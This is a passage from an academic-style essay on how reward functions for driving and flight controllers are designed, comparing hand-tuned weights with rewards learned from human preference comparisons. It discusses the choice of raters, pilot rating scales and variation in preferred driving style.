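Here $d$ is the distance to the other jet, $e$ is the angle between the pursuer's nose and the direction of the other jet, $r$ is the pursuer's roll angle and $h$ is its altitude. The square bracket equals 1 when the altitude is below 50 and 0 otherwise.

With a weight of 100, the penalty for flying too low is large, but the pursuing jet can still make up for it. Suppose that dipping below 50 for one step lets the jet cut a corner and stay 10 units closer to the ideal distance for the next 11 steps. It loses 100 and gains 110, so the dip raises its total reward, which it wouldn't with a weight of 120. The form of the penalty also matters, because the jet loses as much reward at an altitude of 49 as at 5.

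In the follow task, the jet has to turn onto another jet's straight path and stay there. The reward is the negative of the distance, plus 0.05 times the closing speed, plus 10 times the angle between the two jets' upward axes. The landing reward has 15 terms with weights from 0.025 to 10, including penalties for g-force, engine thrust, any gain in altitude and touching the ground before the runway.

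Bewley and colleagues spent several hours adjusting these formulas until the resulting behaviour looked reasonable. They describe the formulas as "among many equally reasonable alternatives" and give the seeming arbitrariness of the process as a reason to learn rewards instead. This arbitrariness did little harm in their own experiment, because they mainly needed known rewards to check the learned ones against. The choice would matter more in a real training simulator. They point out that experts may agree that chasing involves a trade-off between quick response and smooth flight and still disagree about what each means and how much it matters.

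### Tuning to one algorithm

Another weakness of trial and error is that the designer judges the reward by the results of training with one algorithm. Booth and colleagues studied this in a small simulated world that, unlike driving, has an agreed measure of success. A creature lives on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each of 200 steps it has a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty. Its score is the number of steps on which it isn't hungry. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

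Booth and colleagues trained controllers with 5,196 such rewards and ranked the rewards by the resulting scores. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked them again, the two rankings were almost unrelated, so a reward's rank depended largely on the discount factor. Kendall's tau, which equals 1 for identical rankings and is near 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.07. Changing the learning rate, which sets how fast the controller adjusts, gave a tau of 0.11. When they tried 107 rewards with four different algorithms, tau ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. One reward led to a total score of 232,055 with one algorithm and 107 with another.

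A hand-tuned weight can be hard to interpret. A designer who settles on a gap weight of −0.5 because the car then drives well may have learned something about safe gaps, or only that −0.5 compensates for a quirk of the training software. If a colleague later changes the software, the original reason for the weight may disappear.

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, design rewards for the same task. Each had an hour and tried about four rewards on average. All the available algorithms could learn from the plain score, but 97% of participants added hints. After setting three of the numbers, one participant said of the fourth, "I'll just assign some arbitrary small value."

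Sixteen of the 30 participants submitted a reward whose best policy failed at the task in at least some grid layouts, usually because they ranked the four conditions from best to worst and forgot that rewards add up over time. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry only, −0.35 for being thirsty only and −1 for being both. Under this reward, the best policy is to stay at the water and go hungry, because a hungry creature that keeps drinking collects 0.3 at every step. If it sets off for food nine steps away, it has only about a 39% chance of getting there before it becomes thirsty, and once it is both hungry and thirsty it loses 1 at every step until it drinks again.

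The evidence that people fit their rewards to one algorithm is somewhat weaker. Booth and colleagues looked at 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easiest layouts. Fifteen had tried another reward that did clearly better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. Doing better with one algorithm out of three is a weak test, and the study used a single small world. Still, people who design driving rewards have a harder job, because they have no agreed score that would reveal the mistake.

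### The price of a death

In an older example from medicine, better software would not settle what the reward values should be. Zhao, Kosorok and Zeng (2009) simulated a cancer trial in which 1,000 virtual patients received chemotherapy for six months. Higher doses shrank the tumour but made the treatment more toxic. The program learned which dose to give each month from a reward made up of components worth 15, 5, 0, −5 or −60. A cure added 15 and a death subtracted 60.

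They made the penalty for death large because survival is the main outcome in most late-stage cancer trials, but they gave no reason for choosing 60 over 30 or 600. If each cure earns one bonus and the other terms are ignored, a death cancels four cures. A riskier treatment that cured five more patients but caused one more death would therefore score higher, whereas with a penalty of 90 it would score lower. An infinite penalty would not help, because every treatment carries some risk of death and all of them would tie at minus infinity.

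Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012), in *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, called −60 "a rather arbitrary number" and used it to argue for learning from preferences. They wrote that Zhao and colleagues had noticed that such numbers strongly influenced the results. But Zhao and colleagues said only that it was unclear how changing the numbers would affect the treatments, and that the question deserved study.

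Fürnkranz and colleagues then trained a controller on the same simulated disease without assigning a numerical penalty to death. They ranked a treatment in which the patient survives above one in which the patient dies. If the patient survives both, they ranked one treatment above the other when it did at least as well on both peak toxicity and final tumour size. If one treatment leaves a smaller tumour and the other is less toxic, they left the two unranked. The resulting policy had a lower death rate than giving every patient the same fixed dose. But the method can't help a patient choose between a smaller tumour and fewer side effects, which is the trade-off that the numerical reward was meant to settle.

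### The case for setting weights by hand

Anyone who reads the CARLA formula can see that a collision barely lowers the reward. A weighted sum also makes it easy to calculate a correction, as with the crash return of −200,000 above. Knox and colleagues point out that their tests apply to learned rewards too, since both need only the returns of a few trajectories. But when a neural network fails one of these tests, there is no single collision weight to change. They add that nobody can fully evaluate a learned reward without already knowing the right reward, and that trusting it blindly would be unacceptable in a car.

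Some of the faults also have straightforward remedies. Booth and colleagues recommend writing two separate rewards, one to define the goal and one to help the algorithm learn. The designer can then change the second as often as necessary without changing what counts as good driving.

Laws and regulations can supply reasons for particular features. One of the 19 papers rewarded cars for keeping to the right-hand lane when it was free. This feature has a legal basis in some US states, which require it of drivers who aren't passing, but elsewhere it is only a hint about how to drive. Official safety measures are less useful for choosing the weights. California requires companies to report how far their cars travel between disengagements, when the autonomous mode switches off or a safety driver takes over. That measure covers distance and one kind of bad event, but leaves out fuel, comfort and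 most other things that matter in driving.

Knox and colleagues' most ambitious suggestion is to define the reward as the expected change in net profit across everyone affected, including passengers, other road users and the public. Every feature would then be measured in money, so the designer could add them up without choosing weights. Some of the prices already exist. Government agencies use a value of statistical life, which converts small changes in the risk of death into money. The US Department of Transportation set it at $11.6 million in 2020.

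In the overtaking example, passing the truck gains 100 metres, or about four seconds at the truck's speed. If a passenger's time is worth $15 an hour (an invented figure), those four seconds are worth about 1.7 cents. If a life is valued at $11.6 million, overtaking is worthwhile only if it adds less than about one chance in 700 million of killing someone, leaving aside injuries, comfort and fuel. The designer can then try to measure how much risk the manoeuvre adds instead of picking a gap weight. Anyone who objects to the result can dispute the risk estimate or the price of time.

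Other features are harder to price. Breaking a traffic law can lead to a fine, a day in court or time in prison, and there is no obvious way to convert one into another. A passenger may be frightened when the car brakes late, even if there was no danger. Willingness to pay also depends on income, so the designer has to decide whether a rich passenger's minute should count for more than a poor one's. Progress is also difficult to define. Knox and colleagues compare a taxi that always stops halfway with one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest. Both cover the same share of the distance on average, but most people would much prefer the second. Knox and colleagues knew of no driving research that had used money as the training objective.

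## The case that feedback removes arbitrariness and the case that it moves it

*A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) presents preferences as a solution to problems with hand-set rewards, such as misleading hints and unclear trade-offs, and describes preference feedback as "not subject to arbitrary reward choices". *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly holds that non-experts can use preferences to train a controller without accurate reward engineering. Critics deny that using preferences makes the weights any less arbitrary.

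### The argument for removal

1. People recognize good driving or flying more reliably than they can describe it.
2. Raters can compare two clips without sharing a numerical scale, or even having one.
3. Given enough comparisons, the answers determine the weights.
4. So the designer's whims no longer enter the reward.

Bewley and colleagues observe that experts know good handling of a jet when they see it but can't always explain why. In *REvolve*, Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) make the same point about driving, citing the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that we know more than we can tell. In their system, the language model GPT-4 writes reward functions as code, and a driving controller trains on each. People then compare 30- to 40-second clips from different controllers, and their choices determine which reward functions GPT-4 develops further. Hazra and colleagues add that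 anyone who could write a formula for how well a car drives could probably have written the reward in the first place.

This is plausible for motor skills. Many passengers wince when a driver brakes late, but few could say at what deceleration. But Bewley and colleagues concede that experts can put part of their knowledge into words. They treated all of it as unspoken to see how far they could get, and expected real projects to do better by adding some hand-coded knowledge. Their experiment couldn't test the premise, because the judges were formulas like the one for the chase task, and a formula can be written down exactly.

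One argument for comparisons over scores is that a rater who marks clips out of ten has to remember what a seven meant an hour ago. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) warns that such a scale can shift over time and bias the answers. Comparisons also let engineers combine several experts' judgements without first getting the experts to agree on a scoring system. However, the result still depends on how much each expert's judgements count. Suppose a cautious rater always prefers staying behind the truck and a hurried one always prefers overtaking. If each answers ten queries, the fitted gap weight is −0.4, with the other two weights held fixed. If the cautious rater answers thirty and the hurried one ten, it drops to about −0.67, because the number of queries each rater answers determines how much their preferences count.

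The claim that answers determine the weights has a similar gap when answers conflict. Wirth and colleagues write the total error to minimize as

$$L(\pi,\zeta)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha_i\,L(\pi,\zeta_i),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\zeta_i$ is one answer, $L(\pi,\zeta_i)$ is how badly the policy fits it, and $\alpha_i$ is how much that answer counts. The same sum works for fitting a reward. Suppose raters answer 97 queries about routine overtaking and three about near misses with cyclists, and no reward in the model class fits all 100 answers. A reward that misses only the three near-miss answers has an error of 3, and beats one that misses five routine answers. If the designer counts each near-miss answer double, its error rises to 6 and it loses. Wirth and colleagues note that a designer might well want risky clips to count for more, but every method they surveyed gave all answers equal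 weight. They add that the choice of clips to show can have a similar effect.

Supporters can accept all this and still defend the more modest conclusion that choosing how many clips to show does not determine how many seconds of a passenger's time a cyclist's safety is worth. On this view, the designer is like an election official, who chooses the layout of the ballot but not the winner. The comparison is weaker the more often a different layout would have changed the winner.

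### The argument for relocation

1. Every learned reward depends on who the raters are, what question they answer, which trajectories they compare and which model class the program fits.
2. The available reasons do not settle these choices.
3. Settling them differently produces controllers that behave differently.
4. So the arbitrariness persists.

The dependence of learned rewards on the choice of features is hard to dispute. Knox and colleagues note that reward learning traditionally fits only the weights on features already chosen, so "the challenges of choosing attributes remain", though they allow that neural networks could avoid this. Bewley and colleagues, who learn decision trees, call the choice of features crucial and drew up a list of 30 with aerospace engineers. All three of their jet formulas used only features from that list, so a correct answer was always possible. A real pilot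 may care about something that isn't on the list. In *REvolve*, the designers also supply the variables from which GPT-4 builds its formulas.

The main support for the claim that reasons run out comes from work on language models. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl and colleagues (2025) study the latitude that raters have when principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. In two datasets of judgements about chatbot answers, they found that raters had too much latitude and often used it arbitrarily. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) list questions that developers have left open, including whether judgements made at work carry over to ordinary users and whether disagreement between raters is noise or information. But open questions may still have answers, and some of these look like questions an experiment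 could settle.

There is also some evidence that the settings matter. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that training on raters' disagreements reduced toxic output by about 53% more than training on majority votes, and that five-point scales reduced it by about 22% more than yes-or-no answers. These figures are for chatbots, and a car's controller may be more or less sensitive to these settings.

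### Preference collection as survey design

D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) give critics more precise terms in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*. They describe reinforcement learning from human feedback as part content moderation, because it settles what a system may produce, and part survey research, because it elicits, filters and combines people's judgements. They find that current practice for language models falls short of survey research standards on construct validity (whether a question measures what it is meant to measure), on defining the population, and on aggregating and interpreting the answers.

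A driving study could have the same faults. If raters are asked only "Which clip is better?", one may judge comfort and another legality, and the fitted reward will blend the two in unknown proportions. If the raters are whoever signed up on a crowdwork site, it is unclear whose preferences the reward represents.

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) applied the survey view to trajectories and found that rewording the question shifted people's answers slightly. They also cite experiments in which people who believed they were training a system changed their answers, sometimes overriding their own judgement to teach it the norms they wanted. Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes that the visual display influences preferences, and that a rater's preferences can shift over a long run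 of examples even though the fitting program treats each answer as independent. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many answers don't express a preference at all. When they dropped the most inconsistent raters, the majority's judgement about harm reversed for 18.6% of prompts.

The survey view also supports the case that feedback removes arbitrariness. Survey researchers have developed ways to sample a population, test the wording of a question and correct for groups that answer less often. A team that ignores those methods has made a mistake rather than an arbitrary choice, because it had good reasons to use them. D'Alonzo and colleagues' criticism makes sense only because some ways of collecting preferences are better than others.

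### From "chosen" to "arbitrary"

People who argue that feedback moves arbitrary choices rather than removing them often conclude too quickly that a choice was arbitrary because someone made it. A nurse measuring blood pressure chooses a cuff and an arm, but neither choice is arbitrary in the sense that matters here. The size of the patient's arm determines the right cuff, and for most patients either arm gives nearly the same reading.

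*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) shows how much a developer can settle with reasons after deciding what raters are for. The paper is about language models, but the roles it describes for raters also apply to cars.

- **Extension.** Raters stand in for designers who lack the time to judge every clip. A manufacturer with a house driving style should hire people who can reproduce it, ask which clip fits company policy, check their answers against its own and treat disagreement as noise.
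- **Evidence.** Raters know something the designers don't. To learn whether a landing approach is safe, the designers should ask experienced pilots. To learn what road users find acceptable, they should poll road users and keep the percentages, because the spread of opinion is part of what they want to know.
- **Authority.** Raters decide on the public's behalf. They should then be a random or representative group, and the designers should ask how the car ought to behave and accept the answer even when they disagree with it. Low agreement among the raters is no sign of bad data.

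A company that asks three of its test drivers what the public will tolerate has therefore chosen badly, and we can explain why. Developers also need reasons for the role they give raters, but Coyne finds that they seldom state which role they have in mind. Coyne recommends splitting the task, which for a car might mean asking engineers about braking distances and the public about courtesy. Even then, some choices remain open. If raters have authority, Coyne says, developers still need a moral argument to decide whether to train on the majority's verdict or on the percentage of raters who gave each answer.

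Statistics gives designers reasons to choose some queries over others. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review that shares its title with Lambert's textbook, treats the choice of comparisons and raters as a problem of experimental design, in which each query should add as much information about the reward as possible. These methods often rely on local approximations to the reward model. They also take the features as given, so they can't help a designer decide whether to include cyclists.

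The choice of query method may also not matter. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compares methods that pick informative queries with versions that pick at random. With simulated raters who always preferred the clip with the higher reward, the paper's own active method matched or beat the other algorithms on most of 12 control tasks. With answers from real crowd workers, no active method beat its random version. This is only weak evidence that the choice doesn't matter, because none of the methods predicted the crowd's answers well. The test also measured how well the methods predicted answers, and two rewards that predict answers equally well can still produce different driving.

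### Three readings of relocation

The claim that feedback only moves arbitrariness can mean that all of it survives, that some of it survives, or that it survives but is harder to see. An experiment could in principle separate the first two. Take all the hand-tuned rewards that a designer could defend, train a controller on each, and estimate

$$D=P\big(\pi_i(s)\neq\pi_j(s)\big),$$

the probability that two of these controllers, $\pi_i$ and $\pi_j$, drawn at random, act differently in a random traffic situation $s$. Then do the same with learned rewards, varying the raters, questions, clips and model class as far as the available reasons permit. If $D$ is 30% for the hand-tuned rewards and 30% for the learned ones, all the arbitrariness has survived. If it falls to 10%, some has. A value near zero would vindicate the removal argument, and a value above 30% would mean that feedback had made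 matters worse.

The experimenter would have to vary all four settings together, since changing only the model class would miss whatever depends on the raters. They would also have to exclude differences that have a good reason, such as a difference in taste between two owners. Showing that learned rewards work better on unfamiliar roads would not answer the question, because a reward can transfer well and still depend on who happened to rate the clips.

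Knox and colleagues' remark about attributes fits the middle reading, because they accept that data can set the weights and object only that someone must still choose the features. Buyl and colleagues come closer to the claim that all the arbitrariness remains when they warn that training on preferences could become a "kangaroo court", but they limit the warning to cases where nobody reveals how much latitude the raters have.

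The claim that arbitrariness becomes harder to see is about disclosure, and could be true whether $D$ rises or falls. *Helpful or Safe?* gives an example from UltraFeedback, a widely used set of preference labels from GPT-4 rather than people. Two general-purpose reward models agreed with the labels on about 73% and 75% of 500 pairs, but a scorer trained on safety agreed on 45%. The labels apparently favour helpfulness over safety, which someone reading them one at a time could easily miss.

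Developers also publish little about how they collect preferences. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) finds that Google's reports on its Gemini models mention considering gender, age and ethnicity for certain data, but give no details of how the company trained or screened its raters. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, as of 2026 nobody had released an open model together with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect them.

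Still, hand-tuned rewards are often not fully disclosed either, since most of the driving papers that Knox and colleagues studied closely left something out. A fair test would give an inspector everything the developers had published about a car with a hand-tuned reward and a car with a learned one, then measure what share of the choices affecting each car's driving the inspector could find. If the share were as large for the learned reward, this reading would be wrong. Publishing the rater instructions, the recruitment method and the clips would help the inspector find more of the choices behind the learned reward. So would using a readable model class such as Bewley and colleagues' reward trees, which let anyone follow the rules that score a flight, although the rules don't show whose judgements produced them.

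## Choosing whose judgement counts

Before designers can learn a reward from comparisons, they have to choose the raters. They can rate the clips themselves, or ask expert drivers or pilots, passengers, other road users or paid annotators. These people notice different things and have different things to lose, so changing the raters can change the reward even if everyone answers carefully and honestly.

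### From the back seat and from the pavement

A passenger feels every jolt and loses time whenever the car hesitates, but may not notice a cyclist it has just passed. A pedestrian sees the car approaching and has to guess what it will do, but can't feel it brake and loses nothing if the passenger arrives late. An expert driver can judge whether the tyres would have held if the car had braked half a second later. The designers know what they meant the car to do, and they want their project to succeed. Paid annotators usually see only a recording, and they may never ride in the car or meet it on the road.

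Suppose a car approaches a pedestrian standing at the edge of a narrow pavement. In one trajectory it holds 50 km/h and passes 80 centimetres away. In the other it brakes firmly to 25 km/h, passes, and speeds up again. The passenger prefers the steady ride and the pedestrian prefers the slow pass. Each is right about which trajectory is more pleasant for them.

Now suppose that eight in ten passengers prefer the steady ride and nine in ten pedestrians prefer the slow pass (both figures are invented). If 58 of 100 raters are passengers and 42 are pedestrians, the steady ride wins by about 51 votes to 49. With 57 passengers and 43 pedestrians, it narrowly loses. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to this pair gives the higher return to whichever trajectory wins, so replacing one passenger with one pedestrian can change how the car drives past people.

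People who judge from recordings also miss things that someone present would notice. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) introduces BIRD, a benchmark for systems like *REvolve*, in which a language model writes the reward functions. Two of its authors watched clips of simulated robots and rated whether each robot had completed its task. For simple tasks such as opening a drawer, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the simulator's own score, where 1 would mean the same ranking and 0 no relation. For robots that feed, wash or scratch a patient, the correlation was only 0.36, partly because the raters often couldn't see whether the tool was touching its target. One robot that scored well on the benchmark's own reward pressed on the simulated patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms, which a real patient would have felt.

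### Two raters watching robots

The same two raters also judged naturalness, meaning whether the robot did the task in the way they expected. On clips they both rated, their scores correlated at 0.83 for completion and 0.54 for naturalness. This suggests that people agree more about whether a machine did its job than about how it should do it. That would be a serious problem for driving, because in most pairs of clips both cars arrive safely and differ only in how they drive.

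However, the raters had only 24 clips in common for completion and 17 for naturalness. A standard approximation puts the underlying correlation between about 0.6 and 0.9 for completion and between about 0.1 and 0.8 for naturalness. These ranges overlap, so the difference could be due to chance. The raters also gave exactly the same score more often for naturalness (53% of clips) than for completion (42%). Both results can hold because a rater who always scores a little higher than the other reduces the number of exact matches but not the rank correlation.

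Some of the disagreement came from individual raters being inconsistent. When they unknowingly scored a clip a second time, their new scores had a correlation of 0.91 with their old ones for completion and 0.71 for naturalness. Two people with identical tastes and that much inconsistency would therefore have a correlation of only about 0.71 with each other on naturalness. Real differences in taste can explain only the drop from 0.71 to the 0.54 observed between raters, and with 17 clips, that drop may be due to chance.

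*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* calls this part of the work a small study and warns that its two raters, both authors, may not represent people's preferences more broadly. The raters did not know which system had produced each clip, but they knew the purpose of the study. Their agreement depended on what they were watching. For humanoid robots that were supposed to walk or crawl, 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible. Nearly any panel would probably reject a robot that flails across the floor, so the choice of raters matters most when the behaviour is reasonably good.

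### Test pilots and the Cooper-Harper scale

Aviation has a much longer record of asking experts to rate how a machine behaves. Cooper and Harper (1969), in *The Use of Pilot Rating in the Evaluation of Aircraft Handling Qualities*, published a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (uncontrollable) that is still the standard. The pilot flies a set task and then answers up to three questions in order: whether the aircraft is controllable, whether it is acceptable and whether it is satisfactory. The answers narrow the rating to a few numbers, and the pilot picks one.

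In *Fixed-Base Simulator Pilot Rating Surveys for Predicting Lateral-Directional Handling Qualities* (1969), Taylor and Iliff measured how much pilots' ratings differ, using an earlier ten-point scale with similar categories. Pilots rated the same simulated aircraft without knowing its settings. The standard deviation of their ratings was 1.0 for aircraft that handled well and 2.0 for those in the middle of the scale. If ratings form a bell curve around 5 with a standard deviation of 2, about 23% of pilots would call the aircraft satisfactory and another 23% would call it unacceptable or worse.

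The problem also appears in more recent results. In *Handling Qualities Rating Scale* (Turazza, Macedo and Bidinotto, 2024), six experienced test pilots flew simulated emergencies in a moving simulator that behaved like a Boeing 777. Their Cooper-Harper ratings of how hard one task was to fly ranged from 2 to 9. On another task the ratings ranged from 2 to 7, even though all six flights stayed within the limits of a separate numerical test for loss of control.

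Each pilot rated a flight they had flown themselves, so the spread in ratings mixes differences in judgement with differences in flying. Bailey, Jackson and colleagues (2009), in *Cooper-Harper Experience Report for Spacecraft Handling Qualities Applications*, explain how this happens in a common landing test. The pilot approaches to one side of the runway and has to move across shortly before touching down. A pilot who moves across gently may never notice a control fault that a brisker pilot would run into at once. Bailey and colleagues add that engineers looking for hidden faults should want this variety, whereas engineers checking a finished design should tell every pilot how briskly to fly.

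Raters of driving clips don't drive the car, so a study where pilots only watch the flying is closer to their situation. *Understanding Variance in Pilot Performance Ratings* describes one in which 92 airline pilots watched videotapes of crews performing poorly, averagely or well in a simulator. They all used the same form, with six criteria and a five-point scale for each, but the ratings still varied considerably between flight examiners, captains and first officers. These pilots were judging crews, not aircraft, but the result shows that experts can score the same recording differently.

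Asking more people reduces the influence of any one of them. In *The Statistical Treatment of Pilot Opinions on Flying Qualities*, Gedeon (1969) surveyed many experienced pilots and found that the distribution of their ratings became stable as more were collected, so an engineer can estimate how reliable the average of a given number of ratings is. By the usual formula, estimating the average to within half a point with 90% confidence takes about 11 pilots when the standard deviation is 1, and about 43 when it is 2. Few aircraft programmes can afford 43 test pilots, so Bailey and colleagues suggest using a few pilots for longer. They cite a 1963 experiment in which a small group gave the same typical ratings as a larger one and more useful comments.

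### Trained raters at Waymo

Driving researchers have begun to publish trajectories with human scores. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes 4,021 recordings from the robotaxi company Waymo, each 20 seconds long and chosen because it shows something rare, such as a cyclist losing control. For some of these recordings, a program proposes a range of paths the car could have taken over the next five seconds. A rater picks three, at least one of which must be good, and scores each from 0 to 10.

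The raters work from a fixed list of deductions. Each path starts with 10 points and loses 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for unnecessary braking or for inefficiency, such as a pointless lane change. A path whose only fault is a near miss therefore scores 8, and so does a safe path with one needless touch of the brakes and one pointless lane change. The safe path could score lower, because raters may take off extra points when a path has several faults. In practice a near miss often involves a late reaction, which would lose it another 2 points. Still, whoever wrote the list chose the two-to-one ratio. A different panel following the same list would reproduce it, so high agreement among raters would partly measure how well they followed instructions.

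Xu and colleagues call the raters trained and expert, but their account of the labelling omits the number of raters, their backgrounds, how often they agreed and any procedure for settling disputes. If only one person scored each recording, raters could not have disagreed about a score. By contrast, Turazza and colleagues list the flight hours and aircraft types of the seven test pilots they invited. These details show that six had flown jets made by Embraer, the company that helped recruit them, and that none listed the Boeing 777.

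Waymo's raters also see things that nobody on the road could have seen, because their software shows the positions of other road users and lets them skip forward to check what each one did next. This helps them spot a path that would have ended in a collision, but it may make them harsh on a driver who reasonably didn't expect a cyclist to fall. Seeing what happened next can also mislead them about whether a path is courteous, because a pedestrian in the recording reacted to the path the car actually took, not the one the rater is scoring.

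From these ratings, Xu and colleagues calculate a rater feedback score for driving software. If the software's path stays close enough to one of the three rated paths, it gets that path's score, and the score falls quickly as the path strays further. When several rated paths are close enough, the highest score counts. This allows for more than one good way to drive past an obstacle, but it doesn't resolve disagreements between raters over the same path. These judgements have already shaped how software drives, since the developers of the Poutine system used the rater feedback score as the reward in reinforcement learning.

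### Letting an algorithm choose whom to ask

If raters differ in reliability, a program could choose which of them to ask. In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) propose a method for this called teacher selection. They give each rater a rationality level $\beta$, which multiplies the difference in return in the Bradley-Terry formula. A rater with a very high $\beta$ almost always picks the trajectory with the higher return, and one with a $\beta$ of 0 answers at random. For each query, the program predicts how much each rater's answer would improve the accuracy of its estimate of the weights, and asks the rater with the largest predicted improvement.

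A less rational rater is often better to ask than the most rational one, because raters who never err show which option is better but not by how much, as in Knox and colleagues' example of the gamble. A rater with a $\beta$ of 1 would choose the better trajectory about 88 times in 100 if it leads by 2 and about 95 times if it leads by 3. A rater with a $\beta$ of 4 would choose it almost every time in both cases.

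Barnett and colleagues tested the method on an invented restaurant guide, with 21 simulated raters whose rationality levels ran from 0 to 4. Across 100 queries, it learned the weights more accurately than always asking the most rational rater or picking raters at random did. It tended to select the more rational raters first, to determine which option was better, and the less rational ones later, to determine by how much. They also proved that the estimated weights converge on the true weights as the number of random queries grows, as long as every $\beta$ is positive and finite.

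However, the designer has to supply each rater's $\beta$ in advance. If the designer sets a rater's $\beta$ to 4 when it is really 1, the program will calculate a lead of 0.5 instead of 2 from 88 choices out of 100. The designer can't find the right value just by counting a rater's mistakes, because recognizing a mistake requires knowing which trajectory is better, which is what the raters are supposed to reveal.

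Estimating each rater's $\beta$ by counting how often they agree with the others works only if all the raters want the same thing. On a panel of nine passengers and one pedestrian, a pedestrian who sides with the majority on half the queries gets a $\beta$ of 0, as if their different interests were carelessness. The formula then predicts an even chance of either answer whatever the two trajectories are worth, so the program can learn nothing by querying the pedestrian. Barnett and colleagues assume that all raters share one reward, and leave raters with different rewards to future work. This assumption is reasonable if the question is whether a car hit the kerb, but people differ in how they like to be driven, and making the assumption there means deciding in advance that the minority is wrong.

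### Expertise and legal responsibility

Defenders of learned rewards can reply that choosing raters need not be arbitrary, because some people are better qualified to judge or have to answer for the result. Aviation provides a good argument for the first reason. Cooper and Harper point out that a pilot can fly much the same path in a good aircraft and a bad one by working harder in the bad one, which leaves less attention for everything else. The difference would not show up in measurements of the path, but the pilot notices it. An engineer therefore has a reason to ask pilots instead of office staff.

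That reason still leaves many pilots to choose from, and the pilots whose ratings ranged from 2 to 9 were all qualified. Cooper and Harper thought that large disagreements usually come from poorly planned tests, in which nobody has properly explained the task or what the rating is for. If they are right, clearly briefed pilots would give similar ratings, and it would matter little which of them the engineer asked. Turazza and colleagues later briefed every pilot by the same procedure and started each task from the same conditions, and still got the wide spread. But they suspected that some pilots had interpreted a task differently, so their briefings may not have been clear enough to test the claim.

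Expertise can also be the wrong qualification. Bailey and colleagues repeat an old rule that the pilots who evaluate an aircraft should represent the people who will fly it. In exceptional cases, a test pilot rates the aircraft on behalf of the least skilled pilots who might have to fly it. The test pilot then has to guess at their difficulties, just as an expert driver has to guess when rating clips on behalf of a nervous passenger or a pedestrian. The expert may know that a car passing 80 centimetres away at 50 km/h would not have hit anyone, but the pedestrian knows better how frightening it was. Driving skill also can't determine how much that fright should count against the passenger's comfort.

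Legal responsibility is a good reason to give someone a veto. A manufacturer that must pay for collisions, or an official who must certify the car as safe, can reasonably reject any reward that ranks a dangerous trajectory above a safe one, however the raters voted. Responsibility is a weaker reason to let the same party decide everything else. A manufacturer may have to pay a pedestrian its car injures, but is unlikely to owe anything to one who jumps back from the road unhurt. If its own staff rate the clips, they have a reason to take injuries seriously but much less reason to care about frightening pedestrians.

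Neither expertise nor responsibility determines how many passengers and how many pedestrians should judge the car on the narrow street, where the result changed between 57 and 58 passengers in 100. A designer might try to set the mix by counting everyone the car affects. On a 20-minute trip with one passenger, the car might pass 50 pedestrians. Counting people makes passengers about 2% of the panel, and the slow pass wins easily. But each pedestrian is near the car for perhaps three seconds, so counting time makes passengers 89% of the panel, and the steady ride wins. Both ways of counting are fair in some sense, and neither a test pilot nor a lawyer is especially qualified to say which is right.

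## How much preferred driving style differs between drivers

Passengers may disagree with each other as well as with pedestrians. If nearly all of them like to be driven the same way, a manufacturer can learn much the same reward from any handful, but if their tastes vary widely, the reward depends on which passengers the manufacturer asks.

### Describing a driving style in numbers

Researchers describe a driving style by quantities that a car can record:

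- the time gap, which is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the car's own speed, so that 45 metres at 30 metres per second is a gap of 1.5 seconds;
- how hard the car accelerates and brakes, and its jerk;
- lane position, or how far the car sits from the centre of its lane;
- lane-change timing, such as how close the car gets to a slower vehicle before pulling out.

The driving habits that distinguish one driver from another depend on the road. *Driving Like Yourself* (2026) compares recordings of individual people's driving. How often drivers changed lanes and their time to collision (how soon the car would hit the one ahead if neither changed speed) varied more between drivers on highways, while acceleration varied more in cities, where traffic stops and starts.

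The same quantities can describe how a person drives, how they think they drive, or how they want to be driven. Someone might keep a 1.2-second gap to the car ahead, believe it is 1.8 seconds, and want 2 seconds as a passenger. Inverse reinforcement learning from recordings of their driving would estimate the first number, and a questionnaire about their driving habits would collect the second. Only a question about what they want as a passenger would target the third.

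### Driving as people think they drive

Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) measured all three in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, the earlier work on aggressive driving that Palan and colleagues cited. Fifteen students drove a simulated route for 15 to 20 minutes. In a later session they rode as passengers through four stretches of road, two on an expressway and two in a city. They rode each stretch in four styles: their own recorded driving, another participant's, and two that the researchers had recorded themselves, one deliberately aggressive and one deliberately defensive. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed out steering wobbles so that participants wouldn't recognize their own drive, and didn't tell them that it was among the four.

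Participants rated how much they would like each style for everyday use and how similar it was to their own driving. The researchers also gave each style a defensiveness score by averaging measures such as time gap and turning speed on a common scale. Overall, participants preferred a style significantly more defensive than their own. The defensiveness of their preferred style had a correlation of 0.86 with that of the style they thought was theirs, which in turn had a correlation of only 0.40 with the defensiveness of their actual driving. Depending on the stretch of road, 46% to 67% of participants failed to identify their own driving.

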